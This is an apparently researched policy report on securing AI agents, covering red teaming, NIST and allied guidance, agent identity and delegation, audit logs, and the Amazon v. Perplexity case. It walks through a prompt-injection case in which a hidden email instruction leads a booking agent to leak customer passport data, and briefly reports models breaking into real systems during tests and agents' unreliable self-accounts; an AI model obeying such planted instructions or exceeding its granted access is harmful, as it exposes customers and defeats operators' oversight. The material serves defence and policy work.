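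Whether an approval prompt works depends on what it tells the person. An employee at the travel company would have refused "Send 4,000 customer records to an unknown server?", but "Complete the supplier's request?" describes the same action and sounds routine. Approvals also use up time that the agent was meant to save, and someone who confirms dozens of harmless steps a day may stop reading the prompts. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Singapore's May update to its guide for companies addresses automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily. A company should therefore reserve approval for steps like exporting customer data and let fixed rules handle the rest.

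### Vetting add-ons and testing by attack

An attacker can publish a malicious add-on under a name that resembles a trusted one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that companies restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and ask suppliers to list every software component in a product. They also want tool descriptions to follow a standard format and avoid persuasive language, because agents pick persuasively described tools more often.

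The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) warns that adversaries can now plant backdoors, or hidden ways in, within agents themselves. It cites the security firm Koi.ai's analysis of ClawHub, the open marketplace where users of the OpenClaw agent find add-ons. Vetting add-ons would not have helped the travel company, because the attack arrived in an ordinary email. It would matter more to an employee who connected a home-made copy of OpenClaw to a work mailbox. Careful vetting also means waiting for someone to examine each new tool and update, which makes an agent that anyone can extend less attractive.

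Testing by attack, or red teaming, means paying people to try to hijack the agent before criminals do. If the start-up that built the travel company's agent had hired a tester to send hidden instructions to the agent's mailbox, the tester might well have found that the agent obeyed some of them. The start-up could then have cut back the agent's permissions before selling it. The test has to use new attacks, because testing only with known ones can greatly understate the danger, as it did in CAISI's test of January 2025.

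Red teaming costs money and delays a release, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do. Its main weakness is that passing a test proves little. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution that small changes in wording can alter the results of current tests, that the tests only partly reproduce real conditions, and that agents may behave differently during evaluation. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs systems that work 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 tasks would take several hundred thousand realistic trials without a failure, and a start-up is unlikely to run that many.

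### How well the defences hold

Developers' own figures for their 2026 models show hijacking attempts succeeding in a few percent of cases or fewer. Wallsten and Oh Lam describe research, cited to NIST by the Foundation for American Innovation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in which attackers got past defences against prompt injection and similar tricks more than 90% of the time. Both results can be right, because the 90% figure describes attackers who studied a defence and adapted to it, while the developers' tests mostly count how often a fixed set of attacks works within a limited number of tries. The developers' figures are more relevant to a company facing a mass mailing of hidden instructions, and the 90% figure is more relevant to one that holds 4,000 passport numbers and attracts a patient attacker.

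There is also a theoretical reason to expect filters to keep failing. In June 2026 NIST publicised a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails (the rules a developer puts on a model's behaviour) can withstand every possible hostile prompt. Vassilev built on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 work, which showed that a system resting on a finite set of mathematical axioms always has gaps, and that adding axioms to close them opens new ones. Similarly, a developer can add a rule for each successful attack, but another prompt will always get around the enlarged set.

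The proof does not show how to find such a prompt or imply that finding one is easy. Vassilev advises making the search require more resources than attackers have, with permanent red teams, constant updates, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He also believes that every defence built around an AI system could be defeated by some prompt. This is most convincing for defences that have to interpret language, because people can express a harmful request in endless ways. It is less convincing for a network that refuses all connections to unknown servers, since the refusal does not depend on wording. An attacker would have to find an approved route or a flaw in the network software.

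That difference is the strongest argument for the fixed rules and narrow permissions that many proposals share. Monitoring supports these measures but cannot replace them. An operator who notices a strange booking can reverse it, but cannot take back a passport number that has already reached an attacker's server. The agencies ask operators to log what an agent does and watch for unusual behaviour, but they admit that agents can work faster than people can follow and that the logs are often too long and repetitive to be much use.

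The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners conclude that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data. On that advice, the travel company should not have connected its agent to the customer database, however good its other controls were. But companies want agents for tasks such as handling bookings, which is close to impossible without customer data. A company that goes further than the agencies recommend can still follow their advice to start with little access and extend it as the agent proves reliable.

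### What NIST has produced so far

NIST began in January 2026 with a request for information, a formal invitation to comment. It asked about three kinds of risk: attacks that feed an agent hostile data, such as indirect prompt injection; models with a deliberately hidden backdoor; and models that nobody has tampered with but that cause harm by pursuing a goal in the wrong way. The travel company's leak falls into the first category and OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face into the third. NIST excluded weaknesses that agents share with other software, so Moltbook's unprotected database would have been out of scope. It also asked how mature each defence was, whether operators could undo an agent's actions, and what model developers should tell the companies that build on their models.

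In February NIST launched a wider programme, described in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme supports standards written by industry and open protocols for connecting agents to other systems, and it funds or conducts research on agent security and identity. Its stated aims include public trust and "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". NIST does not regulate companies, and the announcement mentions only future guidelines and voluntary standards.

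More than 930 organisations and individuals answered the January request, according to Cybersecurity Dive, although Wallsten and Oh Lam of the Technology Policy Institute in Washington put the number of substantive comments at just over 80. NIST published its summary of the responses in May as report AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which sets no requirements. It found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that established cybersecurity practices still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help companies share information about threats, and promote standards.

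The most common position in the filings was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of writing a separate one for agents. Amazon, Microsoft and CSET took this view. NIST has a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, and a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. An extension, called an overlay or a profile, would state which existing controls matter most for agents and how to adapt them. Companies that already organise their audits around these documents would not have to start again.

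Existing frameworks do not always fit agents, though. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the official definitions of a security incident do not suit an agent that has permission to act and causes harm anyway. There was no intruder at the travel company, so a security team that looked only for intruders would have missed the harm.

Commenters disagreed more about how firm any guidance should be. Trade associations wanted it to be voluntary and to describe results instead of prescribing methods. TechNet, which represents technology companies, told NIST that premature mandates "could freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knew which techniques worked best. It pointed to aviation, where regulators set safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose designs. The comparison only partly supports TechNet's position, because aviation regulators also require manufacturers to show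 that an aircraft meets those outcomes before it flies.

Groups outside the industry put more weight on the risks of waiting. CNAS, a national security think tank, argued that companies now have to trust an agent's judgment as well as its code, and that the field has no mature way to assess that judgment. Without one, it expected adoption either to stall or to go ahead anyway until a serious breach. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, argued that the public and businesses would adopt agents more readily once developers had dealt with deeper problems of security and trustworthiness. Both these groups and the industry believe that insecurity is bad for business, but they differ on whether companies will fix it without being made to.

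Some of the disagreements are commercial. Many companies want every agent to have its own verifiable identity, and several are promoting their own technology for this. ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST that small developers could not meet a standard that assumes every company has the resources of a large cloud company. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that any single company can dominate the process for now, because the comments came from so many parts of the industry. They are more concerned that choosing one technical design would give the company behind it a lasting advantage.

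By October 2026 the responsible centre, CAISI, had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its documents now refer to "SI agents", but the subject is the same, since the definition of an SI agent system is almost word for word the January definition of an AI agent system. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre develops guidelines, helps industry write voluntary standards and evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which could put it at odds with European regulators.

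The centre's most concrete publication on agents appeared that month, after several developers had disclosed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including technical controls, monitoring, shutting an agent down, checking its containment before restarting it, and notifying the government and affected parties. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes in which developers test models. The practices refer throughout to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework, an approach most commenters had favoured.

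They would be of limited use to the travel company because they are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though deployers may use them too. They also define an incident as one in which the agent took significant steps that neither its operator nor an attacker had directed. That definition covers the intrusion at Hugging Face, but not an agent leaking customer records on an attacker's orders.

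On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and ways to counter them, with comments open until December 18. The draft is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. For example, a buyer cannot require protection against "prompt injection" in a contract unless both parties mean the same thing by the term. In early December, NIST's list of the centre's publications contained no finished security standard for agents.

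### Singapore, the allied agencies, OWASP and AIUC-1

Singapore published guidance for agents two weeks after NIST asked its first questions. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, wrote it for organisations that deploy agents. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. The guidance recommends that organisations assess and limit the risks before they start, make particular people accountable, apply technical controls, and tell users what the agent can do and how to use it responsibly. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the framework as a best-practice guide. IMDA updated it on May 20 with case studies from companies that had applied it.

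The allied guidance, which CISA (2026) released in the United States on May 1, is more technical. It sorts the dangers into five groups, including excessive privileges, poor configuration and unclear accountability. It then gives separate lists of practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating an agent, and identifies the main readers for each. The travel company would find most of its duties under deployment and operation, and could use the design and development lists to question the start-up before buying. The guidance is not binding, but a buyer can give it some weight because the agencies that wrote it also deal with real attacks.

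OWASP, a non-profit organisation, is best known for its list of the ten most serious weaknesses in web applications, which programmers have used for two decades. In December 2025 it published a similar list for agents, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The first three risks are hijacking an agent's goals, misusing its tools, and abusing its identity and privileges. The travel company's leak involved all three. For each risk on the list, OWASP gives examples and ways to reduce it. The list is a reference for developers and testers, and OWASP does not certify that products comply with it.

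Agent providers can obtain a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that also insures AI agents. The standard covers security, data protection, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. To get the certificate, a provider has an independent auditor examine its controls and has testers attack its agent. The company has a reason to keep the standard demanding, because it loses money when an agent it insures fails. But it also earns more when more providers obtain certificates, which is a reason to make the standard easier to meet.

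| Document | Author | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent work at NIST | US standards agency | Summary of comments; ten practices for incidents in training and testing; draft classification of attacks | Voluntary; no finished agent security standard by early December 2026 |
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | IMDA, Singapore | Assessing risk, accountability, technical controls, users' responsibility | Best-practice guide, January 2026, updated in May |
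| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Cybersecurity agencies of five countries | Five groups of risks; practices for design, development, deployment and operation | Non-binding guidance, May 2026 |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP, a non-profit | Ten main risks and ways to reduce them | Reference list without a certificate, December 2025 |
| AIUC-1 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Requirements and tests in six areas | Private certification with an independent audit |

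### How a voluntary standard gains force

Wallsten and Oh Lam write that "voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect". They expect a finished NIST standard to become part of government purchasing rules and insurers' conditions, and a measure of reasonable care in lawsuits. A company that wants to sell to the US government or insure its agent would then have to comply, even though no statute required it.

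Purchasing is the most direct route, because a government can refuse to buy a product that fails its tests. NIST's centre has already agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, to help evaluate AI systems when they are bought. Private buyers can set security requirements in their contracts. The travel company could have required the start-up to follow the allied agencies' guidance, have an outside firm test the agent's security every year by attacking it, and pay for losses if it failed to do so. The start-up would have had less success demanding similar promises from the much larger company whose model it rents.

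A certificate reduces the cost of checking a start-up's security, because the start-up pays for a single audit and shows the result to every customer. Without a certificate, each customer has to question the start-up about its security and judge the answers, which a travel company is poorly equipped to do. But audit costs are hardest on small companies, some of which may have a secure product and be unable to afford the audit that would prove it.

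The main objection to all such schemes is that a standard takes years to write, while an attacker can rewrite an email in minutes. The model that CAISI tested would have done fairly well against a checklist of the attacks known in early 2025, but it would still have failed against most of the new ones. Vassilev's proof implies that no fixed list of guardrails will ever be complete. A certificate can also reduce security if the buyer takes it as a reason to stop checking.

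The objection applies to some controls much more than to others. A list of forbidden phrases goes out of date almost at once. Least privilege has been a principle of computer security since the 1970s, and it works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, because it limits the damage whether or not anyone recognises the attack. A standard could therefore fix the limits on access but require testers to devise new attacks each time. AIUC-1 takes a step in this direction by calling for repeated tests while a certificate is valid.

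Agents pose an additional problem because they can change after an audit even if nobody touches the start-up's code. The start-up rents its model, and the model's developer may replace it with a version that resists attacks better overall but is vulnerable to one that the old version resisted. A certificate earned in spring may no longer describe the agent accurately by autumn. For the contract to be useful to the travel company, it would have to require a new test whenever the model changes, and the start-up would need enough notice from the developer to run the test.

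## How can an action be traced to an agent and to the person behind it?

Many of the controls in the proposed standards work only if a system can identify the agent making a request. The travel company's customer database can't refuse passport numbers to the booking agent if it can't distinguish the agent from the employee who uses it. Investigators have the same problem after a leak, when they know which records were taken but have to find out what took them and on whose behalf.

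### Borrowed passwords and shared accounts

Suppose an employee at the travel company gives the agent her mailbox password. The mail service then records her as the sender of every email the agent sends. If the agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the record looks the same as if she had sent it herself. She can't prove that she didn't, and an employee who did steal the list could blame the agent.

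*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post by two of the agency's identity specialists, warns that people now commonly give agents their personal and work passwords. This undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that whoever carried out an action cannot credibly deny it later. Payments and the sharing of health records depend on that assurance. An agent that runs on an employee's computer under her account causes the same problem, even if she never gives it a password.

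A service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, would at least keep the employee's name out of the log. But several programs may share an account. If the booking agent uses the same one as the nightly backup and the newsletter software, the database log shows only that the shared account read 4,000 records.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes an invented case in which a rushed team connects a purchasing agent through an existing service account. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders without competition, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. The team can't clearly establish what happened from its chat traces, fragments of prompts and tool logs, and it never named a person to answer for the agent. Shortcuts that a team with a deadline might well take are enough to cause these problems,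 without an attacker or an unusual failure.

Permanent software keys are no better as proof of identity, because any program that holds one can use it. A post made with one of Moltbook's exposed tokens would have looked exactly like a post by the agent the token belonged to. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. The travel company could then tell from its log that the booking agent had read the records while working for a particular employee.

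### How a person delegates access

The usual way to do this is with a standard called OAuth 2.0. Most people have seen it in use on the screen for allowing an app to access their calendar. Suppose the travel company has an account with a hotel platform, and an employee wants the agent to look up bookings there.

1. The agent sends the employee to the platform's own log-in page. She enters her password there, so the agent never sees it. A consent screen shows which agent is asking and what it wants to do, such as reading bookings but not cancelling them.
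2. When she agrees, an authorisation server issues a token. The server is a program that grants access for the platform. The token carries or points to the details of the permission, including the service where it is valid and the time when it expires.
3. The agent attaches the token to each request it sends to the platform.
4. The platform checks that the token is genuine, that it has not expired and that it covers the request. If the agent tries to cancel a booking, the platform refuses.
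5. The employee or her company can revoke the permission at the authorisation server, without changing her password or cutting off other programs.

Revoking a token does not always take effect immediately. Some platforms check only the token's signature and expiry time, without checking with the server whether the permission is still valid. On those platforms, a revoked token keeps working until it expires, so a token that lasts ten minutes is much safer than one that lasts a year.

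The permissions can also be too coarse, since "read bookings" may cover every booking the company has made. NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which can express something closer to "read this supplier's bookings for next week". Another extension makes the agent prove, with each request, that it holds a secret key matching the token, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it.

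This kind of delegation would not have stopped a hijacked agent from using a valid token for the customer database, but the company would have known afterwards which agent used the token and who granted it.

### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the travel company's agent passes a hotel change to a second agent, which belongs to a booking service. The simplest method is for the first agent to pass on its own token with the request. The second agent could then do everything the first could, and the hotel platform would record the second agent's actions as the first's.

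A safer method is for the first agent to exchange its token at the authorisation server for a new one that names both agents and permits less, a restriction engineers call attenuation. The employee may have the right to change any booking and refund up to 5,000 euros. She might let the first agent change only today's bookings with one supplier and refund up to 1,000 euros. That agent could then obtain a token for the second agent that covers a single booking, allows a refund of up to 200 euros and expires in ten minutes.

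Each handover should narrow the authority because the first agent usually cannot vouch for the second, which may run on a weaker model and read web pages the first has not seen. If an attacker hijacks the second agent, the damage is then limited to one booking and 200 euros. Narrowing also guards against the confused deputy problem. If a handover could widen authority, an agent with few permissions could gain more by asking an agent with broader permissions for help, as Hardy's user did when he got the compiler to overwrite the billing file.

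*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a machine-readable mandate that follows this rule. The sample mandate lets a shopping agent place orders with one shop but not open the shop's administration pages. It caps the value of each transaction and allows 20 requests an hour, between 08:00 and 20:00 Zurich time. The mandate expires after three months, its issuer can revoke it sooner, and the agent may not delegate any of its authority. If one clause permits an action and another forbids it, the prohibition applies. Kroehl's company operates this system, so the paper partly describes a product.

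Actions remain difficult to trace through long chains of agents. According to NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, an industry analysis, OAuth can represent one party acting for another but does not fully cover agent A delegating to agent B, which then calls agent C. The record of who authorised what can fragment, especially if the agents belong to companies whose authorisation servers don't recognise each other's users. A proposed format called Transaction Tokens would carry the original authorisation along the whole chain and help ensure that it narrows at each step. However, tokens cannot erase data an agent has already received, so if the second agent receives a guest's passport number, it can still pass the number on after its permission has expired.

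### What NIST has proposed

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. In February 2026 it proposed doing this for agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out five areas of work:

- telling agents apart from people
- deciding what an agent may do
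- linking an agent to the user who delegated to it
- recording the agent's actions
- tracking where its prompts and data came from

Tracking where data came from might have helped the travel company most, because a system that traced the request for customer records to text in an outsider's email could have refused the request.

Much of the paper consists of questions for industry, which suggests that much is unsettled. Should an agent's identity be permanent or last only for one task? How can an agent prove that it is authorized to take a specific action? How can a company apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do? If an agent combines data from several sources, may the user see the result, which could be more sensitive than any of its parts?

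The standards under consideration mostly predate AI agents. Besides OAuth, they include OpenID Connect, which services use to confirm who a user is, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. South (2025), lead editor of a white paper on the subject, says companies can secure today's agents with existing resources, but highly autonomous agents raise unsolved questions about delegated authority. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, was more cautious in its comments to NIST. It described the identity systems that agents rely on as "still maturing" and saw a gap between what users expect of these systems and what companies have installed.

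The project covers agents that companies run in their own operations and, for now, excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. It could therefore help the travel company control access to its mailbox and database, but not help a hotel's website decide whether to trust the travel company's agent. NIST drew on the comments on the paper for its August blog post, in which it concedes that consumer agents are the harder problem. A business has little control over a customer's agent and may be unable to tell it from the customer if the two share a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops log-in standards, is in the early stages of developing credentials that tie agents to their users.

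The August post mainly describes habits to avoid: sharing passwords, issuing long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under a person's local account, and asking for human approval too often. On October 27, Booth and three NIST colleagues followed it on NIST's blog with nonbinding design tenets for systems that manage agents' identities. The project's planned end product is a practice guide with examples that NIST has built and tested in its laboratories.

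### What agent protocols and signed requests prove

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, relies on OAuth for permissions. A tool that receives a valid token can confirm that an authorisation server granted this access, but not that the user wanted this particular action or that the agent is still following the user's instructions.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google started, lets agents from different makers find each other and exchange tasks. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its abilities and how to connect to it. GrokingClaw, which makes software that generates these cards, notes in its *NIST NCCoE Public Comment* that they can carry digital signatures, though it considers adoption early. A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed the card and that nobody has changed it since. The card may still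 overstate what the agent can do, and the key's holder may be a company that nobody has checked.

Other schemes add an issuer who vouches for the agent. AGNTCY's *Identity* describes verifiable credentials for agents and MCP servers, and compares them to driving licences. People can rely on a driving licence because an examiner watched the holder drive, and an agent's credential is likewise only as reliable as the checks its issuer made.

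Most websites still identify a visiting program by its internet address and a label that the program supplies. Any program can copy the label, and some of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index passed for ordinary browsers. Web Bot Auth, a proposal under discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), would replace the label with a signature. The agent's operator would sign each request with a secret key and publish a matching key, which the website would use to check the signature. shuji-bonji's *Agent Identity* groups the proposal with schemes that give an agent an identity it can use across sites.

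A signed request proves which operator's key signed it. It doesn't identify the user behind the agent or show that the user agreed to anything. People's browsers don't sign their requests, so a site can't tell from a missing signature whether a visitor is a person or an agent posing as one. The Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, told NIST that websites' current defences mostly try to block automated visitors and can't confirm that an agent has a customer's permission. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary of the comments, the coalition wants standards that cryptographically bind an agent to the person who authorised it.

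Even a perfect binding would leave legal questions open. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. A junior employee at the travel company might click "allow" on a screen that gives an agent access to every customer record. The token would be valid even though the company never authorized her to grant that access.

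### What an audit log must contain

The Better Identity Coalition also told NIST that companies must be able to reconstruct events after a failure and to separate what a person intended from what the agent did. According to Kroehl, Singapore's voluntary guide calls for a record of which agent acted and under whose authority. The travel company would need at least six kinds of entry in its records to do this.

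| Entry | What it should show after the leak |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The employee's exact request, which did not mention exporting customer records |
| Content read | The supplier's email in full, including the passage invisible to human readers |
| Tool called | The database search and the web transfer, with their exact settings and times |
| Permission used | The agent's own identifier, the person or company it acted for, and the limits of its token |
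| Data sent | Which 4,000 customers and which details, and the address of the outside server |
| Approval given | None for the transfer, or the exact wording that someone approved |

A gap in the log can make the wrong party look responsible. If the log omitted the text of the email, the agent would appear to have leaked the records without being told to, and suspicion would fall on the start-up or the model developer. If the log omitted the employee's request, she might appear to have ordered the export. If it did not show which records were leaked, the company could not tell which customers it had to warn.

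Investigators also need to be able to match the entries. The mail service, the start-up, the model developer and the travel company may each hold part of the record, with their own reference numbers and slightly different clocks. Attaching a single task number to every step would make this much easier. The log should also record which version of the model was running, because the developer may have replaced it before anyone investigates.

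An agent should not keep its own log, since a hijacked agent could alter or delete the entries. The scaffolding and the database can record its actions from outside. Kroehl's system also monitors the agent from the core of the operating system, where the agent cannot suppress the record. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log their intent as well as their actions, but such entries are of doubtful value because they would be the model's own account of what it was doing. Anthropic has conceded that it relied too much on such accounts when it first assessed its models' intrusions.

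A logged approval may not show that the user meant to allow the action if the user had stopped reading the prompts. NIST compares repeated permission requests from agents to an attack that floods a person's phone with log-in requests until the person accepts one. Agents can also ask users for information during a task. An agent that obtains a user's password this way can act as the user from then on, and later log entries may name the user for actions the agent took.

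A complete log is a risk because it would contain private emails and a second copy of the passport numbers. The travel company could store customer numbers instead of passport details and keep the emails separately, with tighter access. NIST, NSA and CISA include collecting and retaining evidence among their ten practices for incidents in training and testing. A small company has to weigh the benefit of keeping evidence against the cost of protecting it.

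### Public registers of agents

Outsiders cannot read these logs, so a hotel that receives hundreds of false bookings from an unknown agent may not know whom to contact. Some proposals would therefore give agents public identities, much as a number plate links a car to its registered keeper.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an especially far-reaching version, in which an independent registry would link each agent to one or more identified people or companies. Each agent would carry machine-readable legal terms, and software would check its actions against them in real time. Organisations would admit only registered agents, and revoking an agent's authority would act as a "legal kill switch". The paper argues that courts alone are too slow and too far removed from the systems involved to trace responsibility for agents' actions. It lists empirical validation among its open questions, so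 the case for the design currently rests on argument.

A register would help most with agents whose owners want other companies to trust them. Through it, the hotel could find the person responsible for the false bookings, and an owner who expected complaints would have a reason to supervise the agent. A register would have done little for Hugging Face, because a program can break into a system without showing its registration.

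Criminals would also avoid registering, or would register under false names. Kroehl warns that an attacker can create new identities until a scheme based on numbers alone accepts them. People on Moltbook already had dozens of agents each on average, and a hobbyist's copy of OpenClaw has no company behind it to register it. Platforms could turn away every unregistered agent, but an agent that can pass for a human visitor would do so. To keep such agents out, a platform would have to make people prove that they are human, which would make everyone's browsing less private.

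Even honest users of registered agents would give up some anonymity. Today, someone can read a clinic's web page about an illness without giving a name. If they sent an agent with a permanent public identity, the clinic could look up its owner, and other sites could link the visit to the agent's shopping. The registry could reduce this problem by issuing changing pseudonyms and revealing the owner only under a court order. But it would then hold a list connecting people to everything their agents had signed in to, which would attract hackers and governments. If only agents that spend money or handle other people's data had to register, people could still use agents for ordinary reading without registering them.

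Registration also doesn't measure how well an agent resists attack. If the travel company's agent had had a registered owner, a signed card and a valid token, it would still have followed the hidden instructions. The customers would have known sooner whom to complain to, but the attacker would still have had their passport numbers. Buyers might even trust an agent more than they should because it was on an official list.

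Large platforms could gain the most from identity checks, because they would decide which identities to accept. A dominant shop could admit its business partners' agents and turn away a start-up's agent, citing security. Kroehl notes that whoever controls entry to a marketplace can apply its rules in private, and proposes publishing enough evidence for any participant to check independently whether the operator followed its own admission rules. The scheme is voluntary, and a single organisation still runs the registry it relies on. It would expose a shop that broke its published rules, but not one whose rules openly excluded competitors' agents.

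## Does an agent need the platform's permission as well as the user's?

Amazon does not allow outside shopping agents in its store, but some of its customers use them there anyway. The agent shops through the customer's account, which the customer has every right to log in to. The agent provider argues that the customer's permission is enough, while Amazon, which owns the computers, argues that its own permission is also required. The Dublin travel company would have the same problem if a hotel platform where it has an account banned agents.

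### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids

American courts have mostly dealt with this dispute under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against hacking. The Act forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by going beyond the access one has. It covers any computer that affects interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means almost every computer on the internet. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and a company can sue if its losses reach $5,000 within a year, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). The cost of keeping an agent out may be enough to meet that threshold. Amazon's evidence of loss was the many hours its employees spent building tools to block an agent, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*.

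The Act does not define authorisation, so courts look at how the owner controls entry. A password shows that the owner admits only certain people. An owner can also send a notice to stop, usually a cease-and-desist letter, to tell a particular visitor that it is no longer welcome. A visitor that has received such a notice will find it hard to claim that it came in by mistake, which matters because the Act punishes only intentional access.

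The intent requirement is awkward to apply to software. Stockopedia reported that one of the appeal judges at the hearing in Amazon's case asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Wu argues in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary for a Harvard law journal, that current AI systems do not have intentions as people do, so a court has to look for the intent in a person. That person could be the user who gave the task or someone at the company that built the agent.

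### What courts decided before they met agents

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook users had given a rival social network, Power, access to their accounts, and Power sent messages through Facebook. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, but Power continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can turn that person away even if the friend gave permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that Power broke the law by continuing after it received the letter.

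The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. His department's policy forbade such searches, but the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the policy restricted only his reasons for using the database. The Court warned that a broader reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". It described access as a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether a limit that exists only in a contract or policy could count as a gate.

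In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the company hiQ collected LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without a password, although LinkedIn had told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the Act, since nobody needs authorisation to read a page that is open to everyone. But a lower court later found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement, and the dispute ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on its conduct, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

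Under these decisions, an agent that only reads public hotel prices is unlikely to violate the Act, but one that keeps entering password-protected accounts after the platform has told its provider to stop looks a lot like Power.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional assistant that can shop. Amazon (2025) wrote in its cease-and-desist letter that Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reported that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it. Amazon also wanted the assistant to identify itself in the user-agent string, a label that browsers send to websites. Perplexity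 declined because Amazon could have used the label to block it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Act and a similar Californian law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Perplexity had argued from the start that a user's agent has the same permissions as the user, according to Search Engine Journal. In court it added that only users had accessed Amazon's servers, and compared its assistant to the Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout.

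Judge Maxine Chesney rejected that defence on March 9, 2026, and granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a court decides the whole case. Courthouse News quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon". She relied on *Power Ventures*. The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit put it on hold on March 17, the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

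On August 4 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls it the first federal appeals court to consider how the Act applies to agents. The judges first considered who had accessed Amazon's computers, a point nobody disputed in *Power Ventures*. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or company, and the assistant is only a tool. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but the user's browser makes every request to Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. They did not decide whether Amazon's refusal made the access unauthorised.

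The judges also based this reading on the rule that courts interpret an ambiguous criminal statute in favour of the accused, and they feared that Amazon's interpretation would make customers accomplices to a crime for using a shopping assistant. The Californian claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, partly because customers who had a poor experience would blame the assistant they had chosen. They said an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

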